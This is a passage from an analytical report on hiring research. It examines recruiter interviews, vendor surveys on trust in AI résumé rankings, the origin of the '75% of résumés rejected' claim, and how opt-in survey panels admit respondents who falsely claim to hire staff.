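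Even the corrected margin is of little use, because it runs from −1% to 17% and a share cannot be negative. The approximation works badly when so few people give a particular answer. An exact calculation finds the true shares that could plausibly have produced two recruiters out of 25. If the true share were 1%, a random sample of 25 would include two or more such recruiters only about 2.5% of the time. If it were 26%, the sample would include two or fewer about 2.5% of the time. The exact 95% interval therefore runs from about 1% to 26%.

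That range includes both of Resume Genius's figures for all companies, the 6% where AI can advance or reject candidates with limited review and the 25% that also counts screening by rules. It does not include ResumeTemplates' 42%. If the true share were 42%, fewer than one in 4,000 random samples of 25 would contain two or fewer such recruiters. The gap between the Enhancv and ResumeTemplates results is therefore more likely to come from a difference in definitions than from chance, since ResumeTemplates' managers could count knockout questions and Enhancv's recruiters could not.

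All of these calculations assume random selection. Enhancv does not explain how it found the recruiters, and it acknowledges that the results are not nationally representative. Many of the 25 gave their names, and some also named their employers. A recruiter whose software rejects applicants without human review has more reason to decline such an interview than one who reads every application, so the true share may well be higher than 8%.

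The interviews have an advantage over the Pollfish surveys because recruiters use the ATS every day. Enhancv recorded and transcribed the conversations, then sorted the answers into categories, such as yes or no for automatic rejection. But only two people were in the yes category, so one doubtful sorting decision would change the result by half.

### Contradictions in the write-up

Enhancv's report describes the two recruiters inconsistently. In one passage, they use Bullhorn and BambooHR, and both systems reject résumés that miss a match or experience threshold. Another passage describes two recruiters who rely on match scores "definitively". One uses Phenom and automatically rejects low scorers. The other uses Workday and sorts résumés by rank "but still reviews them", so that recruiter does not reject résumés automatically.

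If the two passages describe the same people, Enhancv names the wrong software in one of them, and perhaps only one recruiter actually rejects by content. If they describe different people, the Phenom user is a third recruiter.

| Recruiters counted | Share of 25 | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 rejects by content | 4% | 0.1% to 20% |
| 2 reject by content (as published) | 8% | 1% to 26% |
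| 3 reject by content | 12% | 3% to 31% |
| 21 use knockout questions | 84% | 64% to 95% |

Enhancv names one of the two as Stan, an HR professional in New York. In the quote, Stan describes ATSs in general as "basically rejecting those deemed not to be a good match", without saying how Stan's own system is set up.

The report also gives two figures for knockout questions, 84% and 100%. It qualifies the 100% with "when present", so the most likely reading is that 21 of the 25 recruiters have such questions and all 21 use them. An Enhancv press release, *The 75% ATS Rejection Myth Shattered* (2026), omits the qualifier and says that 100% of recruiters use knockout questions.

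Smaller details conflict too. The smallest employer has 120 workers in one passage and under 100 in another, and BambooHR is missing from the methodology's list of systems. When asked where they had heard that ATSs reject most résumés, 68% of the recruiters named job seekers who had seen it on social media, 20% career coaches and résumé blogs, and 12% the mainstream media. Those shares account for all 25 recruiters, yet about one in ten had supposedly never heard the claim before the interview. These conflicts don't change the 8%, but they suggest that nobody checked the numbers against one another.

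The press release of 31 August 2026 announced "new" research, but it describes the same 25 interviews, which were at least ten months old by then. The two documents therefore count as one study. Enhancv's April 2026 survey of 1,066 job seekers is separate.

Other accounts differ from Enhancv's report on the recruiters or their systems. Customer Service Manager's *The ATS Myth is Costing Your Contact Centre Talent*, written in partnership with Enhancv, describes the 25 recruiters as people who hire call-centre staff. It gives the same interview dates and main percentages, but says the two systems that reject applicants screen for typing speed and experience with Zendesk, a customer service program. Enhancv's report has recruiters from healthcare, construction, publishing and other fields, and mentions neither rule. ResumeGeni, a résumé-checking site, says the two systems rejected only applicants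 who matched none of the requirements, which contradicts Enhancv's examples of a 75% score and seven skills out of ten.

A contributed article on GeekWire says that the 8% use automatic rejection only for "clear dealbreakers" such as a missing licence or work authorization. Those are knockout questions, which Enhancv excluded from the 8%. *Study reveals ATS rarely auto-rejects CVs, debunks 75% myth* (Williams, 2025) reports the figures correctly but attributes one recruiter's statement about reading every application to another recruiter.

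### Match scores

Of the 25 recruiters, 11 (44%) had an ATS that gives applicants an AI match score. Nine of them used the score as a guide, and the other two relied on it definitively.

Enhancv nevertheless reports that match scores are "mostly ignored", based on the other 56%, who "either ignore the feature or don't have it available". The press release went further and reported that 56% disregard the scores in favour of reading applications themselves. If Enhancv's percentages are right, all 14 of those recruiters lacked the feature and so had no scores to disregard.

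Some recruiters who use AI scores give them little weight. Jared Harris of the healthcare provider Sutter Health called the company's fit score "hit and miss" and said "we're not really trusting it". Elizabeth McGee, who hires for a software company, sometimes follows the AI's suggestions but reads the résumé before contacting the candidate. Her check protects the employer when a score is too high, but it doesn't help applicants whose scores are too low, because the software never suggests them.

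Two of the 11 recruiters who had scores relied on them, or 18%, with an exact 95% interval from 2% to 52%. This is Enhancv's nearest equivalent to a share of AI users. One of the two, a Workday user, still reads the résumés, and leaving that recruiter out lowers the figure to one in 11, or 9%. Resume Genius's figures for AI users, 8% and 32%, are both within the 2% to 52% interval.

### Applications that recruiters never open

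Enhancv says that when applicants hear nothing back, it is usually because of the number of applications. Andrew Hills, who recruits for a software company, expected 400 or 500 résumés within a week for a data analyst position. Charkin Whitehead of the staffing company Allegis Global Solutions gets 2,000 for some engineering jobs, and a recruiter who works for Fortune 500 companies and the military mentioned 3,000 or 4,000 for a single role.

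Recruiters handle large numbers of applications differently. Kelly McAvoy, who works in consumer goods, uses filters to see the strongest candidates first, "but we look through everything". Mike Goodman, a technology recruiter in San Diego, would take a posting down at around 500 applications so that he could read them all, which would prevent later candidates from applying. Others may not read every application. A second consumer goods recruiter said that if the first 300 résumés include strong candidates, interviews will probably begin before anyone looks at the rest. Stan, one of the two recruiters whose software supposedly rejects people, would also stop reviewing new résumés after 500 or 1,000.

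Enhancv writes both that nearly every recruiter reviews applications by hand and that many applications "never get seen". Both can be true, because a recruiter can read by hand and still stop before the last application. The interviews therefore do not support the conclusion that a person reads almost everything, though applicants who learn that software rejects almost nobody will probably draw it. ClearanceJobs, a job site for people with security clearances, drew it in its account of the study. It told readers that their résumé is "almost certainly reaching a human being", shortly after explaining that later applications never get a real chance of human review.

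Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and the recruiter has time to read 300 applications. If the employer sets the software to reject the 700 applicants with the lowest scores, Enhancv counts that as automatic rejection. If the software only sorts the applications by score and the recruiter stops after 300, Enhancv doesn't count it, although the same 700 go unread. In that case, the recruiter can still go back to the list if the first 300 disappoint. If the recruiter instead reads applications in the order they arrive, the software doesn't affect which ones go unread.

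Of the recruiters, 52% said applying early helps because they read applications in the order they arrive. Another 36% said it makes little difference because they work in batches or wait until enough applications have come in. Enhancv also asked how many résumés recruiters can realistically read before moving to interviews, but it does not report the answers or how many of the 25 stop reading early. The study therefore gives no estimate of the share of applications that go unread.

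Outside the study, the only evidence is individual recollections. In *Are some 'skills shortages' being caused by applicant tracking systems?*, Brian Kreissl recalled recruiting for a large financial institution more than a decade earlier. The applicant tracking system ranked candidates by their answers to screening questions, and recruiters needed to review "at least the top 30 to 50 per cent" because people lied. Reviewing only that minimum would leave at least half of the résumés unread. ResumeGeni's founder, Blake Crosley, who previously led design at the job site ZipRecruiter, recalls that fewer than 8% of recruiters there opened the second page of a candidate list, but publishes no data to support this.

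### Where the 75% claim comes from

Enhancv presented its interviews as an answer to the claim that software rejects 75% of résumés before a person sees them. That claim goes back to a 2012 CIO article, *Five insider secrets for beating applicant tracking systems*. In it, Meridith Levinson wrote that the systems "kill 75 percent of candidates' chances of landing an interview", crediting this to Preptel, a job search company, and citing no study.

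Its wording differs from that of the later claim. It could mean that three quarters of candidates lose their chance, or that a typical candidate's chance falls by three quarters. It also concerns interviews, which most applicants for a popular job would not get even if a person read every résumé. The article describes ranking more than rejection. In its account, software misreads a résumé, ranks it as a bad match, and helps the recruiter narrow the pool to the ten highest-ranked candidates.

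Preptel sold a tool called Resumeter. Preptel's chief executive, Jon Ciampi, had been a general manager at a company that makes ATSs. *Computer Optimization of Resumes Lead to More Interviews* (Spagnola, 2012) carried an announcement that Ciampi would appear on an online show about getting résumés past ATSs. One topic was how Resumeter could "substantially increase" the chance of an interview.

As others repeated the claim, they began attributing it to research. A year after the CIO article, Kreissl called it "research completed by" Preptel. In Fortune's *How to keep your resume from getting lost in cyberspace* (2014), a reader asked whether software rejects "most" résumés. The columnist supplied the 75% figure and wrote that it "probably came from a study" by Preptel. In *Defeating Robots*, written for the career services firm Careerminds, Hrala (2019) cited the supposed study as finding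 that no human ever sees 75% of résumés.

In *Your job application was rejected by a human, not a computer*, Christine Assaf (2020), who works in HR, traced the citations for the 75% figure back to Preptel and found no study. Assaf also reported that Preptel had closed in August 2013. The article calls the 75% figure false because no data support it, but the figure could still be right. Assaf found an estimate by John Sullivan, a management professor, that ATSs at many large companies screen out about half of all résumés. Assaf wrote to him for more information but had received no answer when the article appeared.

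Many later accounts say that the 75% began as a "2012 sales pitch". Enhancv's press release uses this phrase without naming Preptel. The Interview Guys' *The ATS Resume Rejection Myth* names Preptel but relies on a LinkedIn article, and ResumeGeni relies on The Interview Guys. A magazine credited the figure to Preptel in 2012, Preptel sold help with résumés, and nobody has produced a study to support the figure. It is unknown whether the number came from a sales pitch, a conversation with the journalist or Preptel's own data.

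People arguing against the claim have also produced a weak figure. The Interview Guys quote a recruiter, Jan Tegze, who reports that a human reviews at least 90–95% of applications. ResumeGeni then put this figure in a table that it introduced as Enhancv's findings. Enhancv did not find this, and its interviews make the figure doubtful, because a recruiter who receives 2,000 applications and stops after 300 leaves 85% of them unread.

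Careerminds has since changed its position. In *Are 75% of resumes never read?*, Brown (2026) tells readers to treat the 75% figure as folklore, but warns that a résumé can rank so low that nobody reaches it. The University of Ottawa's Telfer Knowledge Hub still gives the figure as an estimate on its careers page *Beating the Bots*.

### Whether automatic rejection is a myth

*Stop gaslighting job seekers* (2026), from the job site College Recruiter, attacks the reassuring account. In its main example, software ranks 500 applicants and the recruiter looks at only the top 20, so no person compares the other 480 with the job. Any of the 480 would have been read with a high enough score, so the score decided the outcome. The recruiter could have scrolled down, but the employer bought the software so that recruiters wouldn't have to. Ranking those 480 people where nobody looks therefore seems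 as much a rejection as having the software send them a rejection email.

College Recruiter also points out that vendors advertise powerful matching to employers but tell applicants that the same product is only an aid. It suggests this is because a company that admits AI is rejecting people risks looking inhuman and may have to show that the AI is not biased. If that is right, recruiters have the same motives to say no when an interviewer asks whether their software rejects anyone, which is another reason to suspect that Enhancv's 8% is low.

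Job seekers have made a similar argument in court. The complaint in *Kistler et al v. Eightfold AI Inc* alleges that Eightfold's software ranks applicants from 0 to 5 by likelihood of success, that employers typically review only the highly ranked applicants, and that they often discard the others before a human looks at them. Eightfold disputes the claims, according to Fortune (2026).

College Recruiter's article has no data. It refers to a machine that discards 90% of applicants, but that figure has no source, and neither did the 75% figure. Its argument also depends on recruiters working down a ranked list, but 14 of the 25 recruiters in Enhancv's sample had no AI score to rank by. In Business Insider's *AI isn't likely throwing out your résumé. A human is*, Enhancv researcher Bobby Miloev said that scores often just count matching keywords. Applicants can now use AI to add those keywords,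 so many recruiters don't rely on the scores and read applications in order of arrival, which means the ones that go unread are those that came in late.

Ranking also harms most of the 480 applicants less than the example implies. The recruiter only had time to read 20 of the 500 applications, so picking at random would have given each applicant a 4% chance of being read. Most of the people at the bottom lost only that small chance because of the software. The loss is greater for someone who applied within the first hour and would have been among the first 20 in order of arrival.

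College Recruiter is right about employers whose recruiters start at the top of a ranked list and stop before the end. For those employers, "people reject résumés, software doesn't" is misleading. Neither side knows how many such employers there are, but their number is probably growing, judging by what Daniel Chait of Greenhouse said in the Business Insider article. He said that applications used to be "like the line at the deli", with everyone served in order, and that software is getting better at picking out the people with the right skills. The more recruiters trust it to do that, the less reason they will have to read to the end of the list.

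## What recruiters tell software vendors and job boards about trusting AI rankings

Some of the recruiters Enhancv interviewed did not trust the AI match scores they had. Vendors of hiring software and a British job site have asked larger groups about trust, with seemingly contradictory results. In one survey, 8% of respondents trusted AI to make hiring decisions without human oversight, while in another, 85% were confident that their AI tools treat candidates fairly. The 8% is also hard to reconcile with MyPerfectResume's finding that at 65% of employers, AI rejects applicants before anyone sees them.

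In these surveys, "trust" covers at least four beliefs: that AI saves time, that it ranks applicants roughly correctly, that it is fair, and that it can act alone. A recruiter may hold one without the others, for example by thinking that a ranking saves hours but is crude.

### Avature's 8%

Avature sells recruiting software, mainly to large companies. Between September and November 2025, it surveyed more than 180 people worldwide who work in HR, recruiting or HR technology, 61% of them at organizations with more than 30,000 employees. Avature (2026) reported that 62% would trust AI with scheduling interviews, but only 8% with hiring decisions without human oversight. Its announcement does not give the wording of the question.

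Eight percent of 180 is about 14 people. In a random sample of 180, the margin of error would be about four points, so the share would be low even at the top of the range. Even fewer respondents, 2%, completely trust generative AI, the kind that writes text, to make workforce decisions, and 26% do not trust it at all.

Avature found that 64% of the same respondents were comfortable letting AI match candidates to roles, slightly more than trusted it with scheduling. At least 56% of respondents (64 − 8) were therefore comfortable with AI matching but did not trust AI to make hiring decisions alone. Avature grouped matching with answering candidates' routine questions as "repetitive, low-risk tasks", but where recruiters open only the best matches, matching determines which applications they read.

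### HireVue and "fully trust"

HireVue, which sells video interviews and AI-based assessments, has published figures on trust three years in a row. According to its *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report*, 77% of HR leaders use AI weekly or daily, 41% "trust AI systems overall" and 40% trust AI-driven recommendations. HireVue's download page for the report describes the 41% as hiring teams that "fully trust AI", but the report does not use that phrase. The report does not include the survey questions or fieldwork dates.

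The earlier answer scale in HireVue's *The 2024 Global Guide to AI in Hiring* (2024) may help explain what the 41% means. In the guide, 39% of HR professionals trusted AI's candidate recommendations "very much or completely" and 52% trusted them "somewhat or a little", for a total of 91%. The guide also reported that 73% trusted the recommendations, without explaining how it calculated that figure. The share who trusted AI in 2024 therefore depends on which answers HireVue counted as trust.

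HireVue's *2025 Global Guide to AI in Hiring* (2025) compared the 39% with a new figure of 53%, so it apparently counted only the top of the scale. If the 2026 report did the same, its 41% would include people who trust AI "very much", and "fully trust" is too strong. Most of the other 59% would probably have some trust in AI, as 54% did in 2024.

| Report | Use AI at least weekly | High trust in AI systems | High trust in AI recommendations | Screen résumés with AI |
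|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 58% | 37% | 39% | 27% |
| 2025 | 72% | 51% | 53% | 35% |
| 2026 | 77% | 41% | 40% | 43% |

(The 2026 report gives weekly use in the two earlier years as 54% and 70%.)

HireVue presents the difference between 77% and 41% as a trust gap, but the 77% includes any use of AI at work, such as drafting emails in ChatGPT. The last two columns are more relevant to rankings, and their figures nearly match. In 2026, 43% screened résumés with AI and 40% trusted AI's recommendations. HireVue did not publish how many respondents were in both groups, so they could be nearly the same people or barely overlap.

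Trust in recommendations fell by 13 points between the last two reports, although HireVue calls trust "stabilizing". If 1,000 HR professionals answered each time, as they did in 2024, chance would explain a difference of only about four points. A change in who was surveyed might explain more. The 2024 survey covered 1,000 HR professionals and 3,100 workers, whereas HireVue describes the 2026 sample as "over 3,100 global hiring managers" but also publishes results for job candidates. It is therefore unclear how many people, and what kind of people, the 41% is based on.

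### Four kinds of trust

Four more surveys help distinguish the kinds of trust. Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025) includes answers from 665 US recruiters and hiring managers. The polling company Centiment surveyed 1,042 US managers between 7 and 14 May 2026 for the *State of Employee Recruitment Report* by Paylocity, which sells HR software. All the managers had direct influence over hiring at organizations with at least 100 workers.

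HR.com, a website for HR professionals, surveyed 225 of them between July and September 2025 for *Future of Recruitment Technologies 2025-26* (2025), a sponsored report that the vendor Eightfold distributes. The report is the only one of these that prints its questions. CV-Library, one of Britain's largest job sites, published *1 in 3 recruiters admit AI tools is filtering out top talent* in April 2026. CV-Library put its sample at nearly 500 recruiters, but IT Brief UK's *Recruiters warn AI may be screening out strong candidates* (2026) gives the number as 424 recruiters and employers.

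| Belief | A high figure | A low figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves time | 70% of AI users name time savings as a top benefit (HR.com) | 36% of recruiters say it improves the speed of hiring (CV-Library) |
| Its ranking is roughly right | 89% say it has helped them identify more qualified candidates (Paylocity) | 21% of recruiters are very confident that it isn't rejecting qualified ones (Greenhouse) |
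| It is fair | 85% are confident that it treats candidates fairly (Paylocity) | 12% of AI users name fairer hiring as a top benefit (HR.com) |
| It can act alone | None | 8% trust it to make hiring decisions without oversight (Avature) |

The two figures on time measure different savings, since a recruiter can spend an hour less on job advertisements without the company filling the vacancy any sooner. Even so, the CV-Library result is odd, because 83% of the recruiters in that survey use AI to speed up hiring. If both percentages have the same base, at least 47% (83 − 36) use AI to speed up hiring without saying that it does.

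The 89% and the 21% concern opposite ends of a ranking. Recruiters meet the applicants at the top and can judge them, but they rarely see the ones at the bottom. Paylocity's respondents seem aware of this. When asked for their biggest challenge with AI in recruitment, 26% said that it screens out qualified candidates, which was the most common answer. The published answers add up to about 100%, so each person probably picked only one, and others may share the worry but consider another challenge bigger.

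HR.com let people who use AI in recruiting choose up to five benefits from a list, and 32% chose better candidate matching, while only 19% chose improved hiring decisions. These percentages are based on about 130 people, because they exclude the 37% of respondents who did not use AI in recruiting.

HR.com's answer on fairness requires respondents to think AI is fairer than a recruiter, but a respondent may well think AI treats people fairly without going that far. The results on bias differ in a similar way. In HR.com's survey, 58% named bias among their top five concerns, while in Paylocity's, 16% called it their biggest challenge. Neither survey asked how respondents knew, so someone who has never compared rejection rates by race or sex can still report being confident.

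Headlines can also misstate the kind of trust a survey measured. In Greenhouse's survey, 70% of hiring managers said AI helps them make faster and better hiring decisions, but the headline of the announcement said they trust AI "to make" those decisions. That wording suggests trust in AI acting alone, which would make the figure almost nine times Avature's. The recruiters Greenhouse surveyed were less enthusiastic than the managers. Half said AI had improved hiring overall, 25% were not confident in their AI systems at all, and 8% had no idea what the algorithms prioritize.

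Press coverage also went further than CV-Library's published results. The company reported that 28% of recruiters rely on AI to manage a high volume of applications, which could mean screening them, sorting them or answering applicants. The Global Recruiter, a trade publication, reported that 28% rely on it "to screen applications". HRreview's *AI hiring tools 'risk filtering out top talent' as recruiters raise concerns* described the early screening stages as ones where decisions happen "without human input", though none of the published recruiter figures measures that.

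CV-Library also found that 35% of recruiters say they miss top talent because AI lacks human intuition, and 27% say strong applications are filtered out before an interview. These answers show low trust in the ranking, but like MyPerfectResume's figures on mistakes, they are poor estimates of how much talent employers lose.

### Real applicants mistaken for fakes

Greenhouse's next survey, published in November 2026, is more about trust in applications than trust in software. It covered 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in the United States, Britain, Ireland, Germany and Australia. According to Human Resources Director, 90% believe they have turned away real candidates because they suspected a fake or AI-generated application. The article adds that "another 34%" often do so, but the two figures total more than 100%, so most or all of the 34% must be among the 90%.

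The published result does not specify the source of the suspicion, which could be a recruiter put off by a generic cover letter or a fraud check in the ATS. The 90% figure therefore cannot be used to measure rejection by AI. It also reflects suspicion more than confirmed mistakes.

The survey does give recruiters a reason to doubt rankings. Kitson (2026), in *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications*, reported the answers of the 500 respondents in Britain and Ireland. Of these, 55% had seen applicants claim skills they lack, and 25% had seen them hide text in résumés to influence AI reviewers. Both tricks can raise a score without making the applicant any better. (The same article has a subheading according to which two-thirds of managers prefer manual screening to AI. Nothing in the text supports it. The closest figure is the 63%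 of those using AI interviews who said they could evaluate more candidates than by hand, which is an argument for AI.)

Employers have responded with both more human interviews and more AI. In the full sample, 57% had added another human interview, and 52% already used structured AI interviews. Greenhouse, which sells software for such interviews, advises employers to have a recruiter review the AI's scores before advancing or rejecting anyone.

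### Why so few trust AI to decide alone

MyPerfectResume's 65% measures what employers do and Avature's 8% measures what individuals would trust, so the two figures don't strictly contradict each other. Still, if AI rejects applicants on its own at most employers, one might expect more than 8% of the people who work with it to approve. There are three plausible reasons why so few do.

Many people may think of the hiring decision as the choice among finalists, and of everything before it, including early rejections, as sorting. The Avature respondents who were comfortable with AI matching but not with AI decisions fit this view well. Because the same people gave both answers, a difference between samples can't explain the gap. In HireVue's 2025 guide, résumé screening was one of the two most common uses of AI in hiring, at 35%, yet HireVue wrote that HR professionals "don't cite decision-making"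 when asked how their companies use it. Paylocity likewise wrote that recruiters "decide who's actually worth a conversation", though two thirds of its respondents screen résumés with AI.

However, some of the 64% who told Avature they were comfortable with matching may have pictured software that suggests people to contact rather than software that automatically rejects applicants. MyPerfectResume's respondents also readily connected AI with "hiring decisions", since 73% said their employer used it in them. A pollster could settle this by asking the same people whether they trust AI to make hiring decisions and whether they trust it to reject everyone below a minimum score.

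The surveys also reached different people. Only 11% of Avature's respondents said their organization had integrated AI into core HR processes, and 51% were still exploring or testing it. If few of their employers let AI reject anyone, their low trust is consistent with how their employers hire. But most of them worked for very large employers, where SHRM found AI use to be highest, and a company may use AI to score applicants for some vacancies without having integrated it into core HR processes.

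In Greenhouse's 2026 survey, 41% of British and Irish employers used AI interviews. If Greenhouse did not weight the answers, that implies about 58% in the other three countries, a difference of 17 points. The gap between 8% and 65% is 57 points. Different respondents probably explain part of that gap, but they would have to differ far more than they did between Greenhouse's countries to explain all of it.

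The third possibility is that recruiters use tools they don't trust because they can't read every application they receive. Greenhouse's *The AI trust tipping point* (2026) describes AI screening as a "first filter" for recruiters who get more applications than they can review by hand but aren't confident enough to let AI run unsupervised. In Paylocity's survey, 91% called AI essential for managing their current volume. Paylocity concluded that teams rely on AI more "by necessity" than by choice, and found that the heaviest users were the most likely to name missed candidates as their main challenge. HireVue likewise found that résumé screening with AI rose by eight points while trust in its recommendations fell by 13.

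Vendors have an interest in describing their product as unavoidable, and some of the evidence suggests that its users are not reluctant. Only 28% of CV-Library's recruiters said they rely on AI to manage high volumes. In Paylocity's survey, 77% planned to use more AI in recruitment, and at least 52% (67 + 85 − 100) both worked where AI screens résumés and were confident that it is fair. An employer with many applications also doesn't have to let software choose which ones go unread. It could read them in order of arrival or close the posting early, as some of Enhancv's recruiters did. High volume explains why employers accept some filter, but they probably choose AI for convenience and cost.

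Of the three reasons, the narrow meaning of "hiring decision" has the best support, because it appears within a single group of respondents. Heavy workloads help explain why people with doubts keep using the tools. None of the surveys allows an estimate of how much each reason contributes.

### What recruiters say and what they open

Recruiters' stated trust in AI rankings would be weak evidence of how they use them, even if every survey had asked about the same thing. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and a recruiter has time to read 60 applications. The recruiter sorts them by match score, opens the top 60 and rejects 50 of those as unsuitable. The recruiter has disagreed with the ranking 50 times and can honestly tell a pollster that the score is only a guide. But the other 340 applications go unread, just as they would if the recruiter fully trusted the scores.

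The extra human interviews in Greenhouse's survey don't help unread applicants either. They add scrutiny only for applications that reach the interview stage, which by the company's count is three in 100.

A recruiter's opinion of the scores doesn't affect applicants whom the software rejects before the recruiter sees the list. An employee who tells a pollster that people make every decision may still approve the software's rejections in bulk.

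Records of which applications recruiters open would be better evidence than what recruiters say. An employer could sort applications by score for some vacancies, chosen at random, and by time of arrival for the others. If recruiters open far fewer low-scoring applications when the list is sorted by score, the score determines whose applications get read, even if every recruiter calls it a guide.

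## Who answers these surveys and who pays for them

Recruiters may misdescribe their own habits, and some people who answer surveys of hiring managers may not hire anyone. The résumé sites Resume Builder, ResumeTemplates, MyPerfectResume and Resume Genius all found their respondents through Pollfish, which recruits people through phone apps and reward sites and relies largely on what they say about themselves. One company operates two of the four sites.

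### How Pollfish finds managers

Pollfish calls its method Random Device Engagement. The company supplies code that developers build into games, news apps and fitness apps, which then offer their users an optional survey. Those who complete it get a small perk, such as an extra life in a game or a free yoga class. When users first agree to take part, they fill in a profile with their age, location and other characteristics. Pollfish links the profile to the phone's advertising ID so that it can recognize the device again, and sends surveys to a random selection of people whose profiles fit.

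Rothschild and Konitzer (2018) argue for surveying people inside apps they already use in *Random Device Engagement (RDE) with Organic Samples*. Like calls to random phone numbers, these surveys reach people in the middle of ordinary life. Their example is a Harry Potter game that rewards players with energy points. People who join a panel to take surveys may tire of them and start clicking at random, whereas app users came for something else. They also put the cost at a quarter of an online panel's. The comparison is not neutral, because Pollfish's sales address appears throughout the paper and Konitzer co-founded a company that had built its own polling on the technique.

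Pollfish has since become more like the panels it criticized. It now also draws on the reward communities of its parent company, Prodege. According to Prodege's *How the Pollfish Methodology works*, members earn points that they can exchange for gift cards, discounts or donations to charity. In its older description, Pollfish warned that letting people take many surveys for points or cash leads to bias. The résumé companies name only Pollfish, so readers can't tell how many respondents were playing a game and how many were collecting points.

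Prodege describes the approach as "convenience sampling", which means surveying whoever is easiest to reach. Pollfish's selection is random only among people who use its partner apps and sites, have agreed to take surveys and fit the profile. Nobody knows how likely a given American manager is to be in that group, and many have no chance of being in it.

To survey a random sample of employers, a researcher would start with a business register, which lists nearly all firms with their addresses and numbers of employees. The researcher would draw firms at random, usually with separate draws for small and large ones, and ask for a reply from someone at each firm who knows the answer. Because the researcher knows every firm's chance of selection, the weighted answers can represent all firms. Some firms won't reply, but the researcher can count them and check whether they differ in size or industry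 from those that did. A Pollfish client can't sample firms this way, because a company enters the survey only if one of its managers accepts an invitation.

### People who lie to qualify

Pollfish clients can narrow their audience with profile filters and then ask a screening question. In an interview published by Pollfish, staff member Jim Theodoropoulos advises against yes-or-no screening questions because people tend to answer yes. He recommends answer options that don't reveal which one qualifies a person for the survey. He also says many clients wrongly believe that the platform can detect a lie.

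Pollfish's fraud detection looks for suspicious behaviour, such as giving the same answer to every question or typing nonsense. The company says it discards up to 30% of responses. But someone who pretends to be an HR manager can avoid suspicion by answering at a normal speed and varying their answers.

Pollfish tells app developers that its clients pay only for completed surveys and that rewarding people who fail the screening is optional. If a developer doesn't reward them, a user who doesn't hire anyone can get the extra life only by lying.

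When few people qualify for a survey, even a small rate of false claims can fill much of the sample with people who don't qualify. Suppose 1,000 people see the screening question, and 50 of them (5%) really hire staff and say so. If 5% of the other 950 falsely say they hire, about 98 people enter the survey, and only 51% of them really hire. In general, the share of respondents who really hire is p/(p + f(1 − p)), where p is the share of people screened who really hire and f is the share of the others who claim to.

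| People who really hire | Genuine share if 2% of the others lie | If 5% lie | If 10% lie | If 20% lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72% | 51% | 34% | 21% |
| 20% | 93% | 83% | 71% | 56% |
| 40% | 97% | 93% | 87% | 77% |

Profile filters raise the share of respondents who really hire. Resume Builder's conditions on income and education may keep out many impostors, since people with degrees and higher incomes are more likely to hire staff. But inaccurate profiles make the filters less effective. In the Pew opt-in survey that Mercer analysed, respondents who claimed a college degree were 11 percentage points more likely to fail trap questions than those who reported some college education.

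*Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2017) showed that people do lie in this way. In four studies on Amazon's MTurk, a substantial number of participants misreported details such as their demographic characteristics or the products they owned. Chandler and Paolacci say that some had seen the eligibility criteria in the study itself, while others worked them out after being turned away. The paper's subtitle describes the same situation as the calculation above, in which most screening answers are honest but most participants are impostors.

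Wessling, Huber and Netzer describe a test of whether people on MTurk lie to qualify for studies. One of them advertised a study for people who had written more than ten reviews on Yelp, a site for rating businesses. Almost 900 people started it, but all except 33 left when asked for a screenshot as proof. Some of those who left may have been real reviewers who didn't want to reveal their accounts, so the share of impostors was probably below the 96% who dropped out.

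A flu-shot experiment gives a better idea of how many people lie. Lab Manager's *When Research Participation Pays, Some People Lie* reports that 52.2% of a control group said they had recently had a flu shot. The figure was as high as 63.1% among people told that only the vaccinated could join a paid study, and as low as 41.8% among those told that only the unvaccinated could join.

The researchers calculated that between 10.5% and 22.8% of participants lied about their eligibility. These appear to be percentages of the people who were ineligible, since the rise from 52.2% to 63.1% is 10.9 points, or 22.8% of the 47.8% without a recent shot. Offering $20 instead of $5 did not lead more people to lie. Pollfish's in-app perks are worth less than either amount, and the experiment doesn't show whether people would lie as readily for them.

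If 20% of ineligible people lied to enter a survey of hiring managers, nearly a quarter of respondents would be impostors even if 40% of the people screened really hired staff. The true rate of lying could be much lower, because people in the flu study were told who qualified, which a good screening question doesn't reveal. None of the four résumé companies has published its full screening questions, so readers can't tell how easy it was to guess the right answer.

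Impostors have no real hiring process to describe, so their answers can raise or lower a survey's result. Suppose 25% of genuine managers report automatic rejection and 70% of impostors do. If half the respondents are impostors, the result is about 47%. However, Resume Genius's 25% and MyPerfectResume's 65% came from the same platform. Unless one survey admitted far more impostors than the other, lying about eligibility can explain the 40-point gap only together with another factor, such as the different answer choices.

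### What trap questions catch

To estimate how many opt-in respondents were not answering honestly, Mercer asked about things that almost nobody has done. In the Pew survey, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, 8% said they had served on a rare type of icebreaker, and 9% said they had received payments in 2023 from a government agency that closed in 1920. Overall, 18% failed at least one of four such questions. These respondents came from the Lucid marketplace, so the rate on Pollfish may differ.

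The share of respondents who said yes to nearly everything fell from 7% to 1% when people who failed the checks were left out. Prodege says that Pollfish surveys include verification questions, but the résumé companies do not report how many respondents failed any.

Asking people to identify themselves worked less well. Among respondents who agreed to give their name and address, 12% said yes to at least ten of 15 questions, compared with 3% of those who refused. Honest people may guard their privacy more than people who only want a reward. A pollster who asked hiring managers for a work address might therefore lose some of the best respondents, but proof of the job itself, as in the Yelp study, would be harder to fake.

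Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, found that bogus answers can shift approval ratings in opt-in polls by several percentage points. An error of that size matters in a close election but would hardly affect a comparison between 8% and 74%. According to Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling, opt-in polls can match randomly recruited ones on the opinions of all adults, but have produced wrong results for young adults and for relatively rare behaviours.

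Hiring managers can be harder to survey accurately because they are a small part of the population and surveys rely on respondents to say whether they are managers. Automatic rejection by AI may also be rare. If only 6% of companies allowed it, false answers from a tenth of respondents could more than double the survey's estimate.

### What a large sample cannot repair

A larger sample reduces chance error but not systematic error. If impostors raise a result from 25% to 47%, surveying 100,000 people instead of 1,000 will still give about 47%, with a smaller margin of error.

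This happened to a British survey far larger than any of those about hiring. In April 2025 the Bible Society reported that 12% of people in England and Wales went to church at least monthly in 2024, up from 8% in 2018. The polling company YouGov surveyed 19,101 adults for the earlier figure and 13,146 for the later one, Lamb reported for CNN. If both samples had been random, the margin of error on the four-point rise would have been about 0.7 points. YouGov later found fraudulent responses in the 2024 data, and the Society withdrew the report, according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*.

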